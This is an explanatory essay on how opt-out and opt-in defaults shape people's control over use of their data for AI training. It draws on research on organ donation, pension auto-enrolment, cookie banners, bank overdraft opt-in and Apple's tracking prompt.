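# How default rules shape real control over AI training data

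## What a default does, and how people can refuse AI training

Training data are the texts, pictures, recordings and computer code that companies use to build AI models such as chatbots and image generators. A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training changes them, example by example, until the model predicts the data well. Developers need so much data that they rarely ask the people who made it for permission individually. Most schemes that give these people a say are opt-out, meaning the company uses the data unless someone objects. Technology companies present this as a workable compromise. Barbara Rasin, a law student who has written against such schemes, calls it an empty promise to creators. Which description fits depends a good deal on how people behave when a choice comes with an answer already filled in. Behavioural scientists have studied this for more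 than twenty years.

### Who can refuse

Developers get their material by several routes, and the person with the power to refuse differs from one to the next.

The largest source is the open web. AI crawlers, programs that fetch web pages for AI companies, visit sites directly, and many developers also use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Site owners can refuse, usually through robots.txt, a text file that tells named crawlers which pages they may fetch. Obeying the file is technically voluntary, but a server can also decline to send the page. Lawenda (2026) points out in *Who sets the consent signal?* that site owners often do not hold the rights to what they publish. Many also did not write their own robots.txt, because shop platforms and hosting companies write it for thousands of customers at once. Lawenda calls this kind of signal delegated consent. The people who made the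 content may have no say in any of these decisions. In Rasin's example, an artist can keep crawlers off her own website, but the same pictures can still enter a training set from Instagram.

A social platform that trains its own model doesn't need a crawler to collect users' posts, because it already holds them. Account holders can refuse if the company offers a setting or an objection form. Chatbot conversations work in much the same way, although the employer's contract usually decides for accounts an employer pays for. For licensed catalogues of music, photographs or books, whoever can sign the licence can refuse it. This is often a record label, a publisher or an agency, and how much say the musician or author has depends on an earlier contract.

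### The terms

A default is the outcome that applies to a person who does nothing. In an opt-out scheme, the company trains on the data unless the person or rightholder refuses. In an opt-in scheme, it trains on the data only if the person or rightholder agrees. A prompted choice requires people to answer yes or no before they continue, so there is no default. However, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019), a review of organ donation policy, calls this "mandated choice" and uses "prompted choice" for a question that people can leave unanswered, which usually counts as a no.

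Lawenda lists three options for a web platform: refuse AI training on site owners' behalf and tell them so, ask them when they sign up, or set nothing and leave the choice to them. Lawenda calls the third "no default", but a site on such a platform stays open to AI crawlers until its owner acts, so by the definition above its default is permission.

### Why people stay with a default

The best-known demonstration comes from organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 members of online bulletin boards to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group read that residents were non-donors unless they changed their status, another read that residents were donors unless they changed it, and a third had to choose with no default. The share who ended up as donors was 42 percent in the first group, 82 percent in the second and 79 percent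 in the third. Steffel and colleagues note that the decision was hypothetical and the sample unrepresentative. FORRT's *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication of the study, from 2023, which succeeded.

Researchers usually explain such results in three ways, which Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call ease, endorsement and endowment. Ease refers to the effort of changing a status, which normally takes a form, a phone call or a search through menus, and many people never get round to it. In the 2003 experiment it took one mouse click, so effort can explain little of that gap, though it probably explains more in ordinary life.

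Endorsement means that people read the default as advice. *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults* (2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, in which people took the default as a sign of what the policymaker recommended. Endowment means that people judge a change against what they already have, and they weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Someone who already counts as a donor therefore thinks first of what they would lose by leaving the register, while someone outside it thinks first of what they would lose by joining. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger default effects in studies where the default worked through endorsement or endowment.

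Defaults can also provoke resistance. Steffel and colleagues report that when the Netherlands moved to an opt-out organ donor register, many registered donors changed their status to non-donor. They may have done so because they saw the new default as a government imposition.

A fourth reason why defaults hold is that people may not know they have a choice. The experiments can hardly measure this, because every participant sees the question on the screen. A user who has never opened the privacy menu gets the default without weighing anything, and so does a shop owner who has never heard of robots.txt. *The Limits of Defaults* provides some indirect evidence that attention matters. In its four experiments, pooled with four pilot studies, defaults had a clear advantage when people decided quickly and a trivial one or none when they took longer. If a few seconds of thought weaken a default,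 it should be strongest for people who give the question no thought.

### From consent to transplants

Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent to organ donation across European countries. An average of 98 percent of people counted as consenting in seven opt-out countries, compared with about 15 percent in four opt-in countries, according to *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024). This contrast did a lot to make defaults famous. But the 98 percent includes everyone who never objected, so it reflects the rule at least as much as people's wishes.

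Opt-out and opt-in countries differ less in actual donation than in consent. Johnson and Goldstein found only 16 percent more donation in opt-out countries after adjusting for factors such as health care infrastructure and education. Most of the other cross-country estimates of deceased donation that Steffel and colleagues collected lie between 13 and 57 percent, and a few studies found no reliable difference. However, these comparisons can adjust for only some of the many other ways countries differ.

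Dallacker and colleagues partly avoided that problem by following Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales through a change of rule. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7 percent a year under either rule, and switching to opt-out brought no detectable further increase. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million inhabitants, a change that could be due to chance. Living donors fell by 4.59 per million, or 29 percent, apparently because people came to believe that the new rule had solved the shortage. Three of the six countries switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting transplants everywhere, so the exact sizes of these changes are somewhat uncertain.

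Opt-out rules change consent much more than they change the number of transplants, because hospitals also need trained staff and a system for finding donors, and in many countries relatives can still say no. Opt-out may even make the relatives' decision harder. Steffel and colleagues explain that a family under opt-in knows that a registered donor wanted to donate, whereas a family under opt-out cannot tell whether silence reflected a wish or inertia. England switched to opt-out in May 2020, and *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*, a comparison with Spain, notes that consent rates for deceased donation in England have not risen since. Refusals of AI training have a similar weakness, because a changed setting or a line in robots.txt matters only if someone who later handles the data acts on it.

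### How large the effect is

To estimate the effect of defaults in general, not just in organ donation, Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets (73,675 participants in total) that each compared an opt-out version of a decision with an opt-in version. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.68. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual values within the groups; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For yes-or-no decisions, the average effect came to about 27 percentage points.

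The results vary widely around that average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no reliable effect and two showed the opposite effect. Sampling error explains only about 2 percent of the variation between the studies. Defaults had larger effects on consumer decisions and smaller effects on environmental ones, but the type of decision and the other factors that Jachimowicz and colleagues tested explain only part of the variation. One dataset supplied 41,952 of the participants, so the total number of participants makes the evidence look broader than it is.

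Another concern is that researchers may publish their successes and not their failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, though they warn that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much. The broader research on nudges has held up less well. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open, and a default is one kind. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies and found an average d of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. For defaults alone, the average was 0.62.

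Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that allows for unpublished failures, and the overall average fell to 0.04. For nudges that change how options are arranged, a group that includes defaults, the corrected average was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the figure for the group was 0.23. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, were just as sceptical of nudges in general but named defaults as an exception. That exception adds less support than it seems to, because they cite the Jachimowicz meta-analysis for it.

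Maier and colleagues note that an average near zero would not mean that no nudge works. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) questions the near-zero average itself. About 91 percent of the effects in the data are positive. The corrections assume that true effects spread evenly on both sides of their average, so an average near zero implies many harmful nudges whose results were never published. A lopsided spread, with many tiny effects and a few big ones, would fit the same data, and the data alone cannot show which spread is right.

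Defaults probably affect people's choices, and by more than most nudges do. But their average effect is a poor guide to any particular case, so anyone who wants to know what a default does to AI training has to study that case or ones that closely resemble it.

### Four tests of meaningful control

A hypothetical photo shop hangs some of its customers' holiday pictures in its window unless the customer ticks a box on the order form. Customers have meaningful control if four conditions hold. They know about the window display and the box. They can opt out easily, by ticking the box at the counter rather than writing to head office. They get the outcome they prefer, so those who would hate to see their family in the window stay out of it. And their choice takes effect, so a picture stays out of the window after a tick, in the other branches too.

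An arrangement can pass some of these tests and fail others. A large, clear box does little good if the staff ignore it. A shop that displays nobody's pictures gives its shy customers the outcome they want, even if they have never heard of the window, but it makes the decision for them. Delegated consent on the web can also give people the outcome they want without letting them make the decision.

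The third test is the hardest to check, because it requires some knowledge of what people want apart from the default. One possible way to find out is to make people choose with nothing filled in, as the 2003 experiment did. Of the people who chose this way, 79 percent became donors, compared with 82 percent of those who started as donors, so the opt-in rule was what moved people away from the choice they would otherwise have made. An opt-out scheme can therefore give most people roughly the result they would have chosen. Whether it does so for AI training depends on what people think of AI training. Even a prompted choice doesn't perfectly measure what people want, since some have no settled view. When Virginia made its residents answer the donor question, about 24 percent of the first million said they were undecided.

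### What low uptake can mean

Uptake is the share of eligible people who use an option. Suppose three in every hundred customers of the photo shop tick the box. The other 97 may like the idea of the window, may never have read the form, or may have meant to object but gave up when the clerk could not find a pen. Uptake is 3 percent in each case, so the figure alone proves neither that customers are content nor that the shop obstructed them.

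Researchers run into the same difficulty. In a 2015 experiment that Steffel and colleagues review, 4,005 British adults received an invitation to visit the official donor registration site. A pre-ticked box led to 53 percent more visits than a box people had to tick themselves, but fewer than 1 percent of all participants went on to register, and the reviewers could not say why. Few owners of small websites refuse AI crawlers, and the reason is similarly unclear. Lawenda warns against concluding that they cannot refuse, since some may want their pages to appear in AI search.

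Telling these explanations apart takes a second measurement. A survey can show how many people know the option exists. If many more people refuse once it takes only one click, friction was holding them back. If people are prompted to choose and about as many refuse as under the opt-out scheme, most of those who hadn't opted out were probably content.

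## Automatic enrolment in workplace pensions

Workplace pensions are the best-measured case of a default, because payroll records show what each employee did, month by month, for years. Many American employers offer a retirement savings plan called a 401(k). The employee pays in a percentage of salary, and the employer often adds a matching contribution, for instance 50 cents for every dollar. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs employees up unless they opt out, and chooses the default contribution rate and investment fund.

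### One company's switch

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed its pension enrolment rule on 1 April 1998. To join the plan, employees hired before then had to fill in a form or phone the plan's administrator, choose a contribution rate between 1 and 15 percent of pay, and divide the money among nine funds. The company automatically enrolled everyone hired later at 3 percent, with all the money in a money market fund, a very safe investment with low returns. Both before and after the change, the company matched half of employees' contributions, up to 6 percent of pay, starting after a year's service.

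Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the switch with people hired in the year after it, when each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months. In the earlier group, 37 percent were saving in the plan, compared with 86 percent in the later group. The company had dropped a one-year waiting period on the same day, which might have raised participation by itself. But among employees who had to sign up themselves, the participation rate was almost the same, about 49 percent, whether they had waited the full year or been let in early. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from the default.

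The gap between pay bands also narrowed. Participation ranged from 13 to 68 percent across the bands before the switch, and from 80 to 95 percent after it. Other ways for employers to encourage saving seemed to have smaller effects. Earlier studies had linked an employer match to at most about 10 percentage points more participation, and financial education at work to between 8 and 12 points more. Madrian and Shea estimated that automatic enrolment would eventually add 25 points across the whole workforce, including long-serving employees, who already saved more often than new ones.

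The default also determined how much most people saved and where the money went. Of the savers hired after the switch, 76 percent contributed the default 3 percent of their salary, compared with 11 percent of savers hired earlier. Of all employees hired after the switch, 61 percent kept both the default rate and the default fund. About 1 percent of earlier hires had picked that combination, so very few people seem to have wanted it.

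Some employees saved less than they would have under the old rule. If the default had only drawn in people who would otherwise have saved nothing, about 53 percent of new hires would have been contributing 3 percent of pay, but 65 percent were. So roughly one new hire in eight would probably have joined anyway at another rate, and most earlier savers had chosen 6 percent or more. The average rate among savers fell from 7.4 to 4.4 percent of pay, but because many more people saved, average contributions across all employees still rose by 1.1 percent of pay. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports in its literature review that this difference had shrunk to 0.5 percent of pay by 26 months after hiring.

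### More firms, and a whole country

Other employers had similar results. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) examined three large firms with automatic enrolment and found participation above 85 percent at each. About 80 percent of participants initially accepted both the default contribution rate of 2 or 3 percent and the cautious default fund, and half still did after three years. The extra participation raised total savings, but the low rate and the cautious fund reduced them, and on average the two effects roughly cancelled out.

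Beshears and colleagues found 13 studies of automatic enrolment in real workplaces, from the US Army's civilian staff to employers in Afghanistan. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 26 to 91 percentage points within the first year. After two to five years, the increase was 12 to 36 points.

Britain introduced automatic enrolment by law in 2012, starting with the largest employers. It covers employees aged between 22 and State Pension age who earn more than £10,000 a year. The share of these private-sector employees saving in a workplace pension rose from just over 40 percent in 2012 to 89 percent in 2024, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Automatic enrolment*. The law also required employers to contribute, so the rise was not due to the default alone.

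The official opt-out rate is the share of new savers who actively opt out. It was around 8 to 10 percent in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Workplace pension participation and savings trends of eligible employees* (2025). Among people already saving, fewer than 1 percent stopped in any quarter. The department's *Workplace pension participation and savings trends* (2026) notes a rise in opt-outs, and Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher* gives the new rate as around 11 or 12 percent. About 90 percent of eligible employees were saving in 2025, but only about 55 percent of those at private employers with fewer than five staff.

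### Why the long-run gain is small

A high participation rate doesn't show how much people have saved by the time they retire. James Choi and David Laibson, who had worked on the three-firm study, returned to that question with other researchers in *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024). They studied nine American firms that changed the rules for new employees between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after a change with 55,937 hired in the year before, and followed them for up to five years.

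Four of the firms introduced automatic enrolment. Two already had it and added automatic escalation, which raises an employee's contribution by 1 percent of pay every year unless the employee refuses. The other three introduced both at once. To compare people who stayed for different lengths of time, Choi and colleagues calculated the constant savings rate that would have given each person the sum they actually had on leaving the job, after withdrawals. They assumed that people who change jobs find the same kind of plan at the next employer and behave as they did before.

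At the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, employees' behaviour in the first year suggests a gain of 2.2 percent of pay. Over five years the gain drops to 1.8 percent, because many employees who have to sign up for themselves eventually do so and then raise their contributions (Alicia Munnell, *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*).

Job changes reduce it to 1.5 percent. Employees often have to stay a few years before they can keep their employer's matching contributions, and at four of the nine firms anyone who left within three years lost all of them. Depending on the firm, between 43 and 90 percent of new employees left within five years.

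Withdrawals bring the gain down to 0.6 percent. On average, people took 42 percent of their balance in cash when they left their employer. Employers could close an account holding less than $1,000 and post the employee a cheque, and almost all the money in these accounts left the pension system. About half the money in accounts just above $1,000 did. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so the share of savings withdrawn was about 9 percentage points higher among the employees it covered than in the comparison group.

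Adding automatic escalation to existing automatic enrolment raised saving by just 0.2 percent of pay, even less than automatic enrolment itself did. Earlier research had put acceptance of escalation at about 85 percent, but at the five firms with escalation, only 40 percent of the employees still working there accepted the first increase. In a larger sample of 21 firms, acceptance was 43 percent on the first date, 36 percent on the second and 29 percent on the third. Most of those who accepted would probably have raised their contributions anyway, since employees without escalation raised theirs nearly as fast. Changing jobs also puts people back at the lowest rate.

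Escalation may do somewhat better elsewhere. In plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, around 63 percent of employees accept the first increase. When Choi and colleagues assumed Vanguard's acceptance rates, the estimated gain at the five firms rose by 0.4 percent of pay. Across all nine firms, the average gain is 2.6 percent of pay in the optimistic calculation and 0.6 percent in the full one.

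Only part of this decline shows people overcoming a default. Of the 1.6 points lost at the four automatic-enrolment firms, about 0.4 came from the other employees catching up. The rest came from forfeited matching money and withdrawals, and someone who cashes in an account on leaving hasn't necessarily objected to having one. Munnell points out that a few thousand dollars can be welcome to a person between jobs. The refusals of escalation are more direct evidence that people act, as is the finding that about half of the employees still at the automatic-enrolment firms after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month. The sample is only nine firms, and Choi and colleagues warn that a larger one could give quite a different average.

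### What it costs to leave a default

Many people don't bother to change their pension contributions, even when they pass up money as a result. Economists use the amount passed up to infer how much trouble it is to make a change. They can't observe this directly, because it includes attention and the effort of working out what to choose, as well as time.

A hypothetical employee earns $40,000 a year, and her employer adds 50 cents per dollar on contributions up to 6 percent of her pay. She gives up as much as $1,200 a year by not joining the plan. If she still doesn't join, a simple calculation implies that avoiding sign-up is worth more than $1,200 to her. Earlier estimates of this general kind ranged from about $1,000 to more than $3,000.

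Choukhmane (2019), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, argues that such calculations leave out what people do later. Suppose the same employee wants to save an average of 3 percent of her pay over two years. If she saves 3 percent each year, she receives $600 in matching money each year. If she saves nothing in the first year and 6 percent in the second, she receives all $1,200 in the second year. She loses very little by waiting, so a small inconvenience is enough to explain the delay.

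American records fit this account. Over three years, the median total contributions of employees who had to sign up caught up with those of employees enrolled automatically. Choukhmane built this pattern into a model of a whole working life, in which people save, borrow, face changes in their earnings and pay a fixed cost whenever they change their contribution rate. Using data from 34 American plans, Choukhmane estimated that cost at about $250. The model then predicted behaviour well in Britain and in 86 other American plans, though it had not been estimated on data from either.

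The 86 plans also helped test why people stay with the default. Their employers had raised a default contribution rate that was already above zero, and participation fell. We would expect this if people stay because opting out takes effort, since some who would put up with a 3 percent deduction will go to the trouble of leaving when it becomes 6 percent. Choukhmane argues that participation should have risen if people stayed because they were anchored to the default or disliked losses.

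Automatic enrolment does not seem to create a habit of saving. Choukhmane studied British employees who moved to an employer that had not yet introduced automatic enrolment. Those whose previous employer had enrolled them automatically were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new plan than those whose previous employer had not. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

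In the model, automatic enrolment adds almost nothing to most people's wealth over a lifetime. The exception is people with the lowest lifetime earnings, because $250 is a larger share of their income and they are more likely to stay where the default puts them. The $250 figure depends on the model and is not a price anyone paid. The model also assumes the cost is the same for everyone, although some people probably find a pension form much harder than others.

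### A default that most people refused

Germany changed the default for a very different group, people in mini-jobs, which are jobs with very low monthly pay (up to €400 before 2013 and €450 in the years after). Joining the public pension scheme is optional for these workers. Until the end of 2012 they had to opt in, but those starting new mini-jobs since January 2013 have been enrolled automatically. *Opt-in or Opt-out?* (Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, 2026) examined about 185,000 mini-jobs that started between 2011 and 2016.

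Enrolment in the first month rose from about 6 percent to an average of 29 percent. The estimated effect of the default was 23 percentage points, though about 70 percent of workers opted out immediately. A year into the job, the effect had fallen to about 16 points. The income limit rose on the same day the default changed, but excluding jobs that paid more than the old limit made little difference to the estimated effect.

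The 23-point effect is close to the 27-point average in the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. German enrolment ended up low mainly because few people had wanted to join in the first place. The records of about 10,400 people who had started mini-jobs under both rules support this. Among them, 63 percent never enrolled, 2 percent always enrolled, 17 percent followed the default, and 18 percent showed no consistent pattern.

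Most of these workers had little to gain from enrolling. Someone earning €450 a month paid about €17.50 of it into the scheme, and a full year of payments added about 93 cents to the monthly pension. It would take roughly 19 years of retirement to get that money back. The employer paid the same contribution whether the worker enrolled or not, so workers who left didn't lose any matching money.

Bucher-Koenen and colleagues tested the role of incentives by comparing workers who had more or less at stake. The default's effect was about 9 points larger for people within a year of qualifying for a type of pension, because each enrolled month counted for more. It was about 14 points smaller for people whose pay was so low that they had to top up their contribution to a legal minimum. The effect was also smaller for people who held a mini-job alongside a main job that already enrolled them.

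Leaving was simple too. The worker filled in personal details on a one-page form and signed it, without having to choose a contribution rate or fund. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues think this simplicity helps explain why so many left. That is plausible but harder to show, because workers in every mini-job had the same simple choice and much the same form. The evidence therefore comes from comparing Germany with American plans that differ in many other ways.

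The default's effect also seems to depend on whether people know if they are enrolled. The researchers linked a survey to the pension records of 821 people and found that 24 percent had been wrong about this at least once. The default raised enrolment by 21 percentage points among people who always knew and by about 41 points among the rest. Inertia may partly explain this ignorance, since someone who never read the form is more likely to be enrolled and less likely to know it.

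### Who stays at a poor default

Beshears and colleagues studied a British firm whose default contribution rate was far higher than usual and suited hardly anyone, which gives some idea of who stays at such a default. The firm enrolled employees who joined between July 2006 and June 2007 at 12 percent of pay. It added nothing to those contributions but matched the next 6 percent of pay pound for pound. An employee at exactly 12 percent was therefore saving as much as possible without receiving any matching money. Most employees would have done better to save less, or to save more and collect the match.

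Twelve months after joining, 25 percent of employees were still contributing at the 12 percent default. In six earlier reports on plans with a 3 percent default, between 33 and 71 percent were still at the default at a broadly similar stage. The employees were not unusually active overall, since 66 percent kept the default investment fund. They probably knew roughly how much they could afford to save but had much less idea which fund to buy, though the default fund may have suited many of them.

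Those who stayed at 12 percent earned about a third less, on average, than the pattern among their colleagues at other rates would predict. Low earners who left the default moved further away from it than high earners did, so 12 percent seems to have suited them worse, and a good fit probably doesn't explain why low earners stayed. Beshears and colleagues conclude that low earners face higher barriers to making an active choice, such as procrastination or little experience with financial decisions. The evidence comes from a single firm and includes no comparison group of employees who had to sign up for themselves.

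Pay made a similar difference at the American insurance company. Among new employees who earned less than $20,000 a year, 74 percent had kept the contribution rate and fund set by the company, compared with 30 percent of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000. In Germany, about half of the mini-job workers in the linked survey were short of cash. Those workers had good reason not to lock money away until retirement, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to opt out.

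### From pensions to data

Small obstacles probably matter for AI training data too. If inconvenience equivalent to about $250 can delay a decision worth hundreds of dollars a year, much less could keep someone from looking for a privacy setting that pays nothing. Some people are also likely to know less about their options than others, so a default may be wrong for many of those who keep it.

A German mini-job worker who opted out of the pension scheme had €17.50 more to spend every month, starting at once. Someone who refuses AI training usually gets no money for it and may never notice a difference. Low stakes may therefore give users of a website or a chatbot little reason to leave a training scheme, even though they did little to keep German workers in the pension scheme. The German opt-outs don't show that defaults are weak whenever little is at stake. A simple form and an easy exit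 should help people opt out in both cases.

Pension defaults also have a different purpose. Employers and governments enrol employees for the employees' benefit, often with an employer contribution, so those who never open the letter usually do reasonably well. A company that trains on its users' data by default does so mainly for its own benefit, even if the users later get a better product. Widespread inaction is therefore less reassuring for data than for pensions, and even in pensions, the 12 percent default and the German reform affected people who would probably have been better off opting out.

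An enrolled employee sees the deduction on every payslip and can stop it or change the rate while keeping what is already in the account. Someone who starts late can contribute more later. American employees therefore had years of reminders and a way to make up for lost time, which is how the two groups' savings drew closer together. People get no monthly statement showing how their data is used in AI training, and a refusal generally comes too late for models that the company has already trained. A default over data will therefore probably last longer than a pension default, and anyone who objects loses more by waiting to change it.

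## Cookie banners and browser privacy signals

Cookie banners, which ask website visitors to accept tracking, resemble AI training more closely than pensions do. A website can sell more valuable advertising when visitors agree, and it also designs the screen where they can refuse.

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep users logged in or remember what is in their shopping basket, while others let advertising companies recognise the same person on many sites. European Union law allows the cookies a site needs to work but requires consent for tracking. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has set a stricter standard for that consent, which people must give freely and by a clear action. Tracking is therefore legally opt-in, but many websites have designed their banners so that it works more like opt-out.

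### Where the notice sits and which boxes start ticked

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. Most visitors came from a search engine to look up a product, and about 85 percent normally left within ten seconds.

Utz and colleagues tested the same cookie notice in six positions on 14,135 visitors to a website. In the bottom-left corner, 37.1 percent of visitors clicked on it. Only 2.9 percent did when it was a thin bar across the top of the screen, the position used by 27 percent of popular European sites. The researchers suggest that the corner notice covered text people were trying to read. A site can therefore get very few answers by putting the notice where it doesn't cover the text.

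Another experiment compared nine designs across about 36,500 visitors. One design listed categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, with a box for each. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 84 percent of 1,380 accepted when the boxes started ticked, and two of 1,239 (0.16 percent) accepted when the boxes started empty.

These percentages leave out everyone who ignored the notice. Among all visitors who saw a list of categories or companies with the boxes already ticked, around 30 percent of those on phones and tablets and 10 percent of those on computers accepted everything. With empty boxes, fewer than 0.1 percent did. The effect is still very large, but "84 percent accepted" would misrepresent what visitors did.

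For comparison, Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices, gave the researchers data on about 3 million decisions from 2,000 websites. Visitors accepted 98.8 percent of the time when the boxes started ticked and 5.6 percent when they started empty. The websites had chosen their own designs, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap, but it suggests that the German shop was not an anomaly.

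Neither figure measures how many people wanted tracking. When visitors to the German site could choose between "Accept" and "Decline", with neither button highlighted, more of them accepted than declined. Ticking empty boxes takes effort and brings little obvious benefit, so even people who don't mind cookies rarely do it. Some people also accepted because they misunderstood what declining would do. Of 94 people who answered a follow-up question about declining, 28 expected it to lock them out of the site, and 12 expected the site to behave as if they had accepted. Very few visitors took the survey, so the answers don't establish how common these beliefs are.

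Visitors who saw the longer lists declined about as often as those who had a single "Decline" button, even though declining could take five or six more clicks.

### Moving the reject button

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent notices from five large suppliers on 680 of the 10,000 most visited websites in the United Kingdom. Half of the sites had no button for rejecting everything, and only 12.6 percent made rejecting as easy as accepting. About a third counted something other than a clear yes as consent, such as scrolling or visiting the page. Just 11.8 percent met three minimum conditions the researchers drew from European law: consent by a clear action, rejection as easy as acceptance, and no pre-ticked boxes.

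They then tested how such designs affect people's answers. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent notices to pages during their ordinary browsing. Each person answered eight designs four times. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 percentage points when the notice blocked the page and by 23 points when it was a banner. Participants could still refuse on a second screen, but in 93 percent of cases they never went beyond the first. Adding more detailed choices to the first screen lowered consent by between 8 and 20 points.

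The sample was only 40 people, though they gave 1,280 answers between them. They were mostly young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list. Nouwens and colleagues call this a best case, since the average web user probably finds these notices harder to handle.

The researchers also asked participants whether their answers matched their ideal privacy settings, which is the third test of meaningful control. Eleven disagreed, most of them only somewhat, and another 11 agreed only somewhat. Those who explained the mismatch most often blamed the design of the notices. Several felt forced to accept, even though they could have refused on the next screen.

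More recent work supports the finding about extra clicks. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) ran a field experiment that randomised cookie banners. When the banner showed all the options, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. When it hid some options behind an extra click, people became much more likely to choose the ones still visible. An earlier version of the paper, *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, reports that purely visual changes had much smaller effects. On the German site, however, highlighting the only button on a notice in colour raised acceptance from 39 to 51 percent on mobile devices.

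Farronato and colleagues also reach a conclusion that favours opt-out. Many people closed the banner without choosing, and a survey found that they were often confused about what closing it would do. The researchers used a model of people's choices to compare rules. They calculate that if every site has to ask separately, people do best with a banner that shows all the options clearly and treats closing it as acceptance. This is plausible for cookies if most people would accept anyway, because the default saves them a click. But the researchers infer what people want from what they click, and the result would probably change for a use of data that most people dislike.

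### Mild and aggressive pressure

Dark patterns also work when people stand to lose money. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered a representative sample of American consumers a paid data protection plan of doubtful value. About 11 percent signed up when given a plain choice between accepting and declining.

In a mild version, the screen recommended accepting, and people who wanted to refuse had to go through another screen and give a reason. About 26 percent of people signed up. An aggressive version added several pages of information that people had to sit through before they could refuse. About 42 percent signed up, but many people got angry. The mild version more than doubled sign-ups and provoked little resentment, so a company that cares about its reputation may do better with mild pressure.

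People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version. Low earners were also more likely to stay at the unsuitable 12 percent pension default. Both designs left everyone formally free to choose, but they had a larger effect on people with fewer resources.

### Why a protective default can fail

Companies can work around a rule that makes refusal the default, which is the simple remedy these results might suggest. Lauren Willis, an American law professor, examined a case in which regulators set such a default and companies got around it. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) calls a default "slippery" when people leave it more readily than its designers intended.

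Her main example is overdraft fees. American banks used to let customers spend more than they had in their accounts and charge them for it. In 2006 the typical debit card overdraft was about $20 and the typical fee $27. Fourteen percent of customers paid more than 90 percent of all overdraft fees. From 2010, banks could charge for overdrafts on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments only if the customer had agreed in advance. If a customer did nothing, the bank declined the payment and charged no fee. Regulators chose this opt-in rule partly because of research on automatic pension enrolment, and hoped it would protect frequent overdrafters in particular.

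Customers who overdrew most often were the most likely to sign up for overdraft coverage. A few months after the change, one large bank reported that 53 percent of existing customers who had overdrawn at least ten times a year had signed up, compared with 21 percent of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times. Across a small group of large banks, 15 percent of all accounts were signed up by the end of 2010. By 2012, some of those banks were signing up more than half of their new accounts. Community banks that offered overdrafts reported that 60 percent of all accounts were signed up.

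The banks made agreeing easy. They posted reply cards with a single box to tick, stationed staff at cash machines and phoned customers who often overdrew. Some blocked access to online banking until the customer clicked yes or no. Refusing did not stop the offers. In one survey, almost half of those who agreed said they did so partly to end the marketing. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, although no such fee existed. In 2012, more than half of those who had paid an overdraft fee on a cash withdrawal or card payment in the past year didn't believe they had agreed to the service.

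Willis points out that more than three-quarters of people who had recently overdrawn said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay $35. This is some evidence against the idea that frequent overdrafters simply valued the credit, but it isn't conclusive, because people may answer differently at a till without enough money. The default held for most accounts at the large banks in the first few months, but it did least for the people it was meant to help. The false beliefs about fees also make it hard to treat all those agreements as informed choices.

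Willis concludes that a protective default is likely to fail when companies have a strong reason to oppose it and can reach their customers, and when those customers find the decision confusing and are unsure what they want. Confusion and uncertainty normally keep people at a default, but a motivated company that controls how the choice is presented can use both to move them away from it.

An opt-in rule for AI training could easily meet all four conditions. The company wants the data and can ask users for it whenever they log in, using the consent screens that chatbots already have. Many users have only a vague idea of what training involves. The rule would still protect people the company never asks, but its protection for everyone else would depend on how the company was allowed to ask.

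### Apple's tracking prompt

In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. This is a prompted choice between allowing tracking and asking the app not to track.

The banks also made new customers answer yes or no, so requiring an answer cannot by itself explain how well a choice protects people. In Apple's prompt, Apple controls the main question, rather than the company that wants the data, and it designed the two buttons in the same style. An app can explain its reasons, but it cannot keep showing the system prompt to someone who has refused. People can also turn off all such requests in the phone's settings.

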